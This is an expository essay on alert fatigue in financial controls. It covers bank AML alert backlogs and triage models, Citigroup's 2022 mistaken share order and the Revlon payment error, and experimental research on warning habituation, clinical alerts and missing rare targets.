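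The evidence that reviewers had too much work is strong. It includes the U.S. Bank memos, TD Bank's backlogs, and the tens of thousands of flagged wire customers whom nobody reviewed. The documents in these cases don't settle whether the reviews that were done became less accurate. To find out, a bank could have a second team review closed alerts without knowing the first decision, or mix cases with known answers into the queue, and then compare error rates in busy and quiet weeks.

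U.S. Bank's caps may have protected its investigators from alert fatigue. Security Blanket's 500 alerts a month came to about 17 for each of 30 investigators, plus the Query alerts. The caps kept the other alerts out of the queue, so the known damage came from alerts that nobody opened. TD Bank's backlogs show that its reviews were late, which is harmful when money moves on within days, but late reviews can still be careful.

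Staff shortages also depend on timing. An investigator at the European bank said that alerts arrived in batches, so the bank could need many people for the first 10 to 12 days of the month and then have no work for them. Spreading the batches out would ease the peak without changing any threshold.

Zhang and colleagues write that more alerts than their analysts could handle would make reviews worse. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the number of alerts and comparing the decisions.

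### Letting a second model close or rank alerts

Many banks want software to reduce the queue before people see it. In *automated triage*, the rules still produce alerts, and then a model estimates how likely each one is to be real. The bank can close the lowest-scoring alerts automatically or have reviewers start with the highest.

The European bank tried both. Its model scored alerts from some of the simpler rules for risk, on a scale from 1 to 100. In one version, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%, and a separate team evaluated the closed alerts. In the other, coordinators used the scores to decide which alerts to hand out first. One investigator said the main risk was that alerts the model had closed would turn up later in a larger case and have to be reopened. Gerlings and Constantiou relied on 23 interviews and on observing the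 work, so their study is better evidence of how staff used the model than of how many real cases it closed.

Eddin and colleagues' model removed 80% of false alerts and kept over 90% of the real ones. Applied to 10,000 alerts of which 300 are real, it would leave 1,940 false alerts and at least 270 real ones. The share of alerts that are real would rise from 3% to about 12%, and the workload would fall by more than three-quarters. But up to 30 real cases that the bank's own rules had flagged would close without anyone reading them.

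Better data reduced this loss. The model kept close to 80% of the real cases when it used only each account's own payment history, and about 12 percentage points more when it also counted how many other accounts each one dealt with and how many those accounts dealt with in turn. These results come from tests on past alerts, and Feedzai has a commercial interest in them.

Ranking alerts leaves them all open, but if reviewers never reach the bottom of the list, an alert there gets no more attention than one the model closed. Showing reviewers the score could also lead them to look less carefully at low-scoring alerts, which would be a form of automation bias.

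OCBC's system goes further, scoring customers directly instead of sorting the alerts from older rules. A model uses 280 features of each customer's accounts and payments to estimate the probability that the customer is a mule. A language model then writes a short explanation for the analyst. In the first month of live use, with three full-time analysts, the bank compared it with the old rules:

| | Old rules | New system |
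| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | About 129 | About 269 |
| False alerts | About 82 | About 33 |

The analysts received more alerts but wasted less time, and found about twice as many money mules. Each handled roughly 100 alerts a month, or about five per working day. If the result holds beyond a month, it is a good reason to improve detection before hiring more reviewers.

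The 89% may be somewhat too high, because the analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the language model's explanations, which could have persuaded them in doubtful cases. In tests on 20 confirmed cases, the language models sometimes exaggerated how much a feature had contributed to the score, occasionally by a factor of ten. It would have been better to have a second group of analysts review the alerts using only the account data.

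The bank also chose its threshold with staffing in mind. Each week the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 because they found it best balanced catching mules against avoiding false alerts. They acknowledge that a lower threshold would catch more mules but overwhelm the analysts. In tests on past data, about one in five known mules scored below 0.8. Those tests used only cases that someone had already reviewed, so the true share could be higher.

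Like U.S. Bank, OCBC limited its alerts to the number its reviewers could handle. Every bank has to do this to some extent, because its staff is limited. But OCBC measured what its threshold missed and published the result, whereas U.S. Bank stopped measuring and hid its caps from its regulator.

Triage models also learn from past reviews. If investigators wrongly closed a certain kind of case for years, the model learns to treat such cases as harmless. Once it closes them automatically, investigators no longer make decisions that could correct it. A bank therefore needs people to keep reviewing a random sample of the alerts its model closes, which is another form of below-the-line testing. This takes time from the investigators the model was meant to relieve, so a bank short of staff will be tempted to drop it.

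## Two errors at Citigroup: 646 warnings overridden, three approvals given

The money-laundering cases don't settle whether people check less carefully when they get too many alerts. A mistaken share order at Citigroup in London can be examined in more detail, because two regulators reconstructed it almost minute by minute. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, each published an account in a *Final Notice* (2024). Citigroup had made another expensive mistake less than two years before, when three people approved a payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon that was more than 100 times too large.

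### A number in the wrong field

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked to sell Citigroup some futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks share prices in many countries. Citigroup would lose money on the trade if prices fell, so a trader set out to sell European shares to offset part of the risk, starting with $58 million.

The spreadsheet tool that the trader could have used to work out the list of shares was unavailable. At 08:54 the trader instead picked a ready-made European index in PTE, the order system. The screen had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit cost about $7,684, so PTE created a basket of orders to sell 349 different shares, worth about $444 billion in total, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

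The trader did check the basket's value, using a field that PTE calculated by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The outside data feed that supplied the price was down that morning, so PTE used −1 instead and the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Several other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

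### One pop-up with 711 messages

At 08:56 PTE displayed a single pop-up, headed "Trade Limit Warning", which listed 65 hard blocks and 646 soft warnings. (Fortune mistakenly reported 711 pop-ups.) The pop-up had room for 18 lines, so reading all 711 messages would have taken 40 screens. Most of the soft warnings concerned single orders that were worth more than $50 million or exceeded 30% of the shares normally traded in a day.

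The most important message was at the bottom of the list. Citigroup had a soft limit of $100 million on a basket's total value, which the desk called "wave notional", and this basket was 4,440 times as large. But without the data feed, the warning gave no amount. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". PTE treated the missing value as another soft warning, when it could have refused the order until the value was known.

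The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first without scrolling down. The hard blocks still cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion, because each was above $2 billion or 200 million shares. PTE then displayed a "Final Trade Confirmation" showing that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total. The trader clicked "OK". The orders were reaching Citigroup's trading algorithm by 08:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both screens in at most 40 seconds.

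The length of the list doesn't fully explain the mistake. The orders in the intended basket would have averaged about $166,000, and each line gave the reason for its warning, so carefully reading almost any line about an order's value should have revealed that something was badly wrong. The final confirmation was short and correctly showed a total about 3,400 times what the trader wanted to sell. It seems more likely that the trader had already checked the size, believed it was right, and treated both screens as formalities.

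### Alerts on other desks

The algorithm was designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, which limited the damage. Citigroup's systems rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets, and the algorithm received the other 284, worth $189 billion. Within six seconds it had generated an information alert for each of them, because they all exceeded $25 million.

The desk that normally watched for these alerts was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it had handed monitoring over to another desk because of staff leave. That desk usually monitored orders from outside clients, and it didn't escalate the alerts. As share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the drop, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause.

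Automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion. A third team, which watched for disorderly markets, should have seen these suspensions, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts it was meant to receive. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had found the error. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected it to show a $1.075 billion position that would gain Citigroup money if prices rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, mostly in European shares and growing fast. The trader went back to PTE and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

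Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both fines include a 30% discount because Citigroup settled.

The covering desk had a good chance to stop the sales, since its screen showed that all 284 alerts came from one trader. But a single alert that one trader was selling $189 billion of shares would have been much harder to overlook.

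Citigroup had encountered a similar problem in May 2018. A client wanted it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders for being too large. Staff saw the alert about the purchase, split the order in two and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They didn't see the alert about the sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring tool didn't link related orders or rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff had been working through the alerts in sequence.

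### The limits before and after

Citigroup changed several limits within 11 days of the 2022 error:

| Limit | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft limit on a whole basket | $100 million | No change reported |
| Hard limit on a whole basket | None in London, $4 billion in New York | $4 billion in London too |
| Hard limit on each order in a basket | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard limit on an order, as a share of average daily trading | None for orders sent to the algorithm, 95% for orders that bypassed it | 95% for both |
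| Price move at which the algorithm suspends an order | 15% | 5% |

New York had used a hard basket limit since 2013. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order before any of it reached the market, as would the limit based on daily trading. The FCA considered the missing basket limit so central that it based its fine on nine years of revenue, starting from the month New York introduced its limit.

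Citigroup raised the price-move limit from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic was making prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed the new limit for the next two years. On 2 May it suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. A 5% limit would have suspended more. Citigroup had nothing like the fraud-rate rules for European payment providers to force it to revisit this temporary setting.

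A limit on single orders can't replace a limit on the total. A basket of 349 orders, each just under $2 billion, could have reached almost $698 billion without breaching the old single-order limit. The new limit of $250 million per order would still allow a basket of that many orders to reach about $87 billion.

The $4 billion basket limit is also generous, at 69 times what the trader meant to sell. Someone who types $580 million instead of $58 million will still get only soft warnings. But entering dollars in the units field multiplies an order by the index price, so at 2022 prices the limit would block any such order meant to be worth more than about $520,000. It is sensible to leave smaller errors to soft warnings, because a hard limit needs only to stop orders that nobody could have intended.

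### Overload on one morning

One long list of warnings isn't evidence of alert fatigue, which would depend on what traders saw on ordinary days. Neither regulator gives figures for how often traders saw or overrode these pop-ups, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's account contains two clues from 2020.

In November 2020 a trader on the same desk was selling shares to offset a client's $12.5 million trade when a pop-up warned that some orders carried a price limit. The trader closed it and sent the orders, later explaining that traders "frequently received the pop-up" because of problems with market data and price limits. This time the warning was relevant, because a software update meant for clients' orders had also applied price limits to Citigroup's own orders. The limits slowed the sales and caused a small loss.

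The other clue is an internal audit from August 2020, which found that managers weren't monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits, including those in PTE, were appropriate. Citigroup could have counted the overrides and timed how long traders spent on each pop-up. If traders had dismissed nearly all the pop-ups within a couple of seconds, managers would have known the warnings were of little use.

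The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the screen "may even have trained" traders to dismiss warnings. This is plausible, and experiments on repeated warnings have found such an effect. But one trader's word "frequently" is weak evidence that it happened at Citigroup, and PTE's pop-ups could have been common even if 711 messages were unusual. The 2022 error shows overload in a single event, but it doesn't prove that the trader's attention had worn down over months or years.

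### Three approvals for Revlon

The Revlon payment involved much less information and more people. In August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking business, was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. Revlon wanted to pay them $7.8 million in interest as part of a deal to restructure the loan.

Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no direct way to do this. According to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full, then send the principal (the borrowed money itself) to an internal "wash account" to keep it inside the bank.

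Judge Jesse Furman described the details in his 2021 trial judgment. Under the manual, Flexcube users had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The person who set up the payment entered it only under PRINCIPAL, so Flexcube sent the lenders the entire principal as well as the interest. About $894 million of this was Citibank's own money.

Citibank required three people to approve such a payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. An employee of Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered the payment, a second Wipro employee checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough. The checker emailed the manager that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The manager answered, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

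Reading the screen more carefully might not have helped them. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, by the law firm Lowenstein, discusses a Flexcube screenshot in which the field for the principal shows an internal ledger account. Anyone who thought this field controlled where the principal went would have seen what they expected.

Flexcube also displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. As Furman noted, the warning didn't state the amount. The $7.8 million in interest was supposed to leave, so the same warning would presumably have appeared if staff had filled in every field correctly. It therefore couldn't help them tell a correct payment from a disastrous one.

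The next morning, one of the Wipro employees saw that the previous day's figures were badly wrong. Even then, the manager in Delaware initially thought Flexcube had malfunctioned.

Citibank asked the lenders to return the money and recovered about $385 million, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank August 11* (2022), a summary of the appeal. Other lenders kept about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could, because Revlon owed them the money and he found that they had no reason to suspect an error. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to believe that such a sophisticated bank had made a mistake of that size. In September 2022 an appeals court overturned the ruling, because the loan wasn't due for another three years and the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have made inquiries.

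### Why the third approver added little

Additional reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer overlooks 10% of errors through inattention, independently of the others. Suppose also that 5% of errors come from a false belief that everyone in the department shares, so that no reviewer there can catch them. The share of errors that get through is then:

| Reviewers | If all misses were independent | With a shared false belief behind 5% of errors |
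| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any shared belief of this kind. The second reviewer is valuable, while the third and fourth barely reduce the errors that get through. They could increase those errors if each reviewer checks less carefully because others are checking.

Two employees are unlikely to fall for the same scam, but they can easily share a misunderstanding of the same software, especially if they learned it from one another. At Citibank, the manager also received the checker's conclusion with the request, which made an independent judgment less likely.

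A different kind of check would have worked better. Even someone who didn't know how Flexcube worked could have compared the total leaving the bank, about $900 million, with the $7.8 million Revlon had asked it to pay. The bank could also have checked whether Revlon had supplied the money, and would have found that the principal was missing.

### The $81 trillion credit

The mistaken $81 trillion credit of April 2024 had a simpler cause, the zeros pre-filled on a back-up screen. No one needed to understand complicated loan software to see the problem. Lake (2025) pointed out in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that the sum was more than one and a half times the market value of all the companies in the S&P 500.

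Anna Kooi, who leads the financial services practice at the accounting firm Wipfli, told Lake that a mistake missed by two employees could indicate gaps in training or alert thresholds, or "cultural complacency around due diligence". All of these are possible, but the public accounts don't include what the second official saw or how many other entries were waiting. Nothing in them suggests that either employee faced an unusual number of alerts, so the case is poor evidence of alert fatigue.

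Citigroup's spokesperson told Estrada that the entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, and credited its detective controls with finding it promptly.

### Would more approvers or warnings have helped?

The three errors had different causes, and in each case somebody found the error by looking at a different figure:

| | Revlon payment, 2020 | Share order, 2022 | Account credit, 2024 |
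| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended amount | $7.8 million | $58 million | $280 |
| Amount entered | About $900 million | $444 billion | $81 trillion |
| People who let it through | Three | One | Two |
| Main cause | A shared false belief about the software | A misleading value, then too many messages | A screen pre-filled with zeros |
| What revealed it | The previous day's figures | The trader's risk position | Account balances |
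| Time until someone noticed | Overnight | 11 minutes | 90 minutes |

Nobody caught any of these errors by rechecking the original entry. But these cases can't show that a second approver is useless, because they include only errors that got past the checkers. Citigroup's approvers presumably stop many wrong payments that never make the news.

A colleague who knew the plan was to sell $58 million, and who saw only the final confirmation, might well have noticed the $196 billion figure and stopped the 2022 order. That would have been much less likely if the colleague had also received the 711 messages or had relied on the field that displayed −58,000,000. In the Revlon case, a fourth approver from the same team would probably have agreed with the other three. The $81 trillion entry already had a second reviewer, so a colleague might also have missed the error in the 2022 order.

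More warnings would have helped even less. Citigroup's systems produced 711 messages for the trader and 284 information alerts for the covering desk, and neither set led anyone to cancel the order. Reducing the number isn't enough either, because the third team's filter left only eight suspension alerts and the team's email still came 20 minutes too late. Better information could have helped, such as a warning to the Revlon approvers that $900 million was about to leave the bank.

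ESMA recommends making people retype details before they override a soft block, but whether this catches an error would also depend on which details they retype. If PTE had required the trader to retype the number of units, the trader would have entered 58 million, which would have matched the original entry. Entering 58 million as the basket's value in dollars would have exposed the error if PTE had compared it with the correct total.

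### Hard limits in practice

Hard limits are the most convincing remedy for the 2022 error, because they would have worked even though the trader wasn't paying attention. Linklaters concludes from the two regulators' findings that trading firms should now have four such limits: on the value of a whole basket, on each share in it, on an order's size relative to daily trading, and on how far the price may move.

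Fixed limits suit trading baskets because no one on that desk should ever need to sell $444 billion of shares. They suit loan payments less well because an agent bank sometimes has to pass on a genuine repayment of $900 million, and a cap low enough to stop the Revlon error would also block such repayments. For loans, it makes more sense to tie the limit to the transaction and block any payment above what the borrower has instructed and funded. Similarly, the back-up screen in 2024 could have rejected any amount above the $280 already in the system.

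Traders also shouldn't be able to change their own limits without approval. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. Only 31 of these raised the limit. All of them required approval from a risk committee, but the traders didn't know this and never asked for it. By ESMA's definition, a limit that traders can change themselves isn't a hard block.

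Software faults can also disable a limit without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some checks in the system that sends orders to exchanges, because another system already performed them. A bug switched off the control against duplicate orders too. Four months later, Citigroup sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, and more than a million in total before its staff stopped them. The exchange spotted the problem first. Citigroup's monitoring staff had received no alerts because the control that should have produced them was off.

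A firm can discover such gaps only by testing its limits. Citigroup tested each system separately, and the Prudential Regulation Authority criticised it for never testing what happened after a trader overrode a soft warning by mistake. If staff had deliberately entered an oversized basket in a test version of PTE and clicked through the warnings, they would probably have discovered that London had no limit on the total.

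## Experiments on repeated warnings and rare errors

The regulators who investigated Citigroup's share order couldn't establish whether months of pop-ups had led traders to stop reading them. Experiments can answer this kind of question because researchers control how many warnings people see and know which ones matter. Nearly all such experiments concern software warnings, hospital alerts or searches for hidden objects, so applying them to payments takes some judgement.

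### Five days in a brain scanner

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation directly. Each of the fifteen participants, all young adults, lay in a brain scanner at the same time of day for five days while a device tracked their eyes. They saw 260 images each day, for three seconds each. Of these, 160 were security warnings, such as antivirus alerts, and the rest were ordinary software screens. The participants rated how serious each warning was.

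There were 40 different warnings, and each appeared four times a day. Half always looked the same, while the other half kept changing. A changing warning might have a red background one time and an exclamation mark the next, or it might jiggle or grow as it appeared.

On the first day, participants' eyes stopped an average of 9.1 times on each warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen 19%, to 7.4. Brain areas that process images also responded more weakly with each repetition. For comparison, the researchers showed some new software images every day, so they could tell habituation from general tiredness.

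Within a day, the number of stops fell by about 0.31 with each repetition of an unchanging warning and by about 0.20 with each repetition of a changing one, so varying the appearance slowed the decline by roughly a third. Attention partly recovered overnight. Participants regained about 0.37 stops, or half of what they typically lost over a day's four viewings, and they regained less as the week went on.

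Someone who has read a warning three times already knows what it says, so looking at it less isn't necessarily a mistake. Few people also see 160 warnings in 15 minutes under normal conditions. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, which measured decisions in a more normal setting.

### Three weeks of app warnings

In this experiment, 102 students used an online app store on their own Android phones for three weeks. Every weekday they had to download three unfamiliar apps and rank them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started. The students believed the store was independent,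 but the researchers ran it and assigned the permissions at random.

Each student saw about five warnings a day, or 71 in total, and 37% of them listed a forbidden permission. For 55 students the warnings always looked the same, and for the other 47 they varied among 16 designs. The share of risky apps that students rejected fell in both groups:

| Warnings | At the start | After three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
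| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changed appearance | 87% | 76% |

Varying the design of the warnings prevented about two-thirds of the decline. Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after at least a day without warnings.

The number of warnings was realistic, since someone who approves company payments could easily see five requests a day. More than a third of the warnings were correct, so false alarms can't be the main reason that students stopped heeding them. A bank that made its alerts far more precise might still see attention fade.

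Another possible explanation is that some students may have reasonably concluded that the warnings didn't matter, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app and rejecting one meant finding a replacement. But at the end, students still rated the forbidden permissions 6.0 out of 7 for concern, against 2.0 for the safe ones. Giving the warnings a new colour or animation also kept many students complying, even though it added no information about the danger. I would expect neither result if students had decided that the risk was low.

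Payment prompts pose a further difficulty because only the amount and payee change from one to the next. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people clicked through a rapid series of identical messages, and only 14% noticed immediately when the text changed. Changing a prompt's colour at random might make approvers look again without making them read the amount, so it would make more sense to vary the prompt when the payment is unusual.

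Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them. Giving the warnings a distinct look, or making people respond to them in a different way, reduced the effect. People who are used to phone notifications may therefore respond less to an approval request that looks like one, even if the company sends only two requests a week.

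### Reminders in New York clinics

Hospitals and clinics have far more experience with alerts than most payment departments. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinics' software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

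The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and less than 1% of drug warnings. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit accepted a 30% smaller share of their reminders. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance.

If the 30% figure holds across the range, sending more reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician who gets three per visit accepts 20% of them, which is close to the typical values in the study:

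| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 7% | 0.41 |

The peak at three is a rough estimate, and the statistical uncertainty in the 30% figure means it could be anywhere from two to five. The study also compared different clinicians instead of changing the number of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. The calculation still illustrates how an extra alert can do more harm than good by reducing attention.

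### Overload or desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why acceptance falls. If the cause is overload, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more alerts to sort through, more complex patients or more uninformative repeats. If the cause is desensitisation, which is much the same as habituation, they should respond well to a new reminder and then gradually respond less, even if the total number of alerts stays the same.

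The results mostly fitted the overload explanation, although the number of patients and visits made no difference. To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, probably because patients who came later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

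This seems to contradict the app experiment, but six reminders are a weak test. The clinicians were also seeing thousands of reminders a year in the same format, so they may already have been used to any new one. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians therefore probably do become desensitised to at least some alerts.

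The evidence on alert volume is also mixed. A review of earlier hospital studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But when a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug warnings, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. A more recent review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. That study relied partly on nurses' self-reports.

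### Overrides that are correct

Across the hospital studies that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. Many of these overrides were justified, although the figures are often quoted as evidence of alert fatigue. For example, a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. In the New York study, clinicians who had overridden a drug warning overrode 99.9% of later repeats for the same patient. This could reflect either carelessness or a sensible decision made once.

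Ancker and colleagues didn't know which overrides were mistakes, so they couldn't show that patients would be safer if clinicians accepted more alerts. Likewise, a reviewer who releases 98% of flagged payments may be making no errors if 98% of them are legitimate. To measure fatigue, a company has to find out how many of the illegitimate payments the reviewer stopped.

The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff describe quickly dismissing alerts that appear at the wrong moment, such as when they have opened a patient's chart to do something else. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as extra work and interruptions, but 14 reported positive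 effects.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect, and it is a separate problem from the number of alerts. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated X-ray images of luggage. When the share of images that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

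The effect also occurs in professionals. When researchers slipped test cases into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity had no reliable effect on *sensitivity*, which is how well people can tell targets from everything else. It did raise the *criterion*, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

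A simple model shows why a reviewer might behave this way. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are bad, and that a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each one looks. Good payments score 0 on average and bad ones score 2, with a normal spread of 1 around each average. The reviewer stops every payment above some cutoff:

| Cutoff | Bad payments missed | Good payments stopped | Total errors |
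| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 3.3 | 90 | 5 | 95 |

In this model, the cutoff that produces the fewest errors is 1 + ½ ln(*good* / *bad*), where *good* and *bad* are the numbers of each kind of payment. This cutoff is 1 if half the payments are bad, and 3.3 if there are 99 good payments for every bad one. At 3.3, the reviewer makes very few mistakes overall but misses 90% of the bad payments. That is a poor outcome if a missed fraud costs far more than a delayed payment. If it costs 99 times as much, the cutoff with the lowest total cost is 1.

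The formula doesn't include the length of the queue, so giving a reviewer ten payments a day instead of 40 wouldn't change the cutoff if bad payments remained just as rare. Better detection would change it by raising the share of alerts that are real. In the earlier example of a bank that cut its false positives to a tenth, that share rose from 1.8% to 15%, which would reduce the miss rate in this model from 84% to 45%.

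Most of the experiments set the target rate at 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. One exception is a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for some of the difference.

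People miss some errors because they respond too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded faster when targets were rare, and often realised their mistake just after pressing the button. Misses became much less common when people could correct their last answer. A payment system could similarly wait a minute after approval before releasing the money, so the approver could cancel. This would help an approver who clicked too quickly, but not one who never noticed the problem.

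### Planting known errors

The prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. That remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that larger rewards for finding rare targets can also help, but that they had less influence than how often the targets appeared.

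Many airports already make threats seem more common by using software that inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners learn immediately afterwards that it was a test, and those who miss too many of these images in a month get more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that adopted this system detected more threats than airports that hadn't. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and governments keep the performance data secret.

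Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four laboratory experiments, in which students searched for a letter among similar ones. Each real target appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays with known targets increased detection in every experiment, usually by several percentage points, without increasing false alarms. In the last experiment, students' detection of the most frequently tested target rose from 71% to 79%.

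However, the benefit was limited to the type of target planted. In one experiment, students had to look for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, they found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often.

Planting fake invoices with altered bank details might therefore train a company's approvers to notice that error but not an extra zero in the amount. The company would need to plant every kind of error it wanted caught, and add new kinds as thieves changed their methods.

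A company would also need many planted errors to match the first experiment, in which one display in six was a test. A fraud reviewer with 42 real alerts a day would need about eight more, or 84 minutes of extra work at ten minutes each. Planting fewer could still help measure performance. If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate for that kind of error is probably between 12% and 28%, which is far more informative than a record of approvals. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, so a company that already uses dual control may gain more from the measurement than from improved attention.

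### Watching a system that usually works

Attention also fades when people have to watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in Mackworth's experiments disappeared at once, whereas a screening scan stays on the display until the radiologist moves on. A payment request also stays open until someone answers it, so Mackworth's results apply better to staff who monitor a live feed of transactions than to those who approve payments one by one.

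In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor reliable automated systems less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. This affected both experts and beginners, and practice alone didn't prevent it. The finding matters for approvers in finance departments, who usually have other work and see payments that software nearly always prepares correctly.

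### Browser warnings that people heed

None of this means that people ignore all warnings. In 2013, Chrome and Firefox collected data on more than 25 million security warnings from users who had agreed to share it. The share of warnings that people clicked through varied widely:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site may contain malicious software | 7% | 23% |
| Site may be trying to steal personal details | 9% | 18% |
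| Site's identity or security is in doubt | 33% | 70% |

Users heeded most browser warnings in five of the six categories, perhaps partly because they saw few of them. Chrome users who received any malware warning in the roughly one-month study saw fewer than three on average, whereas students in the app experiment saw about five warnings a day.

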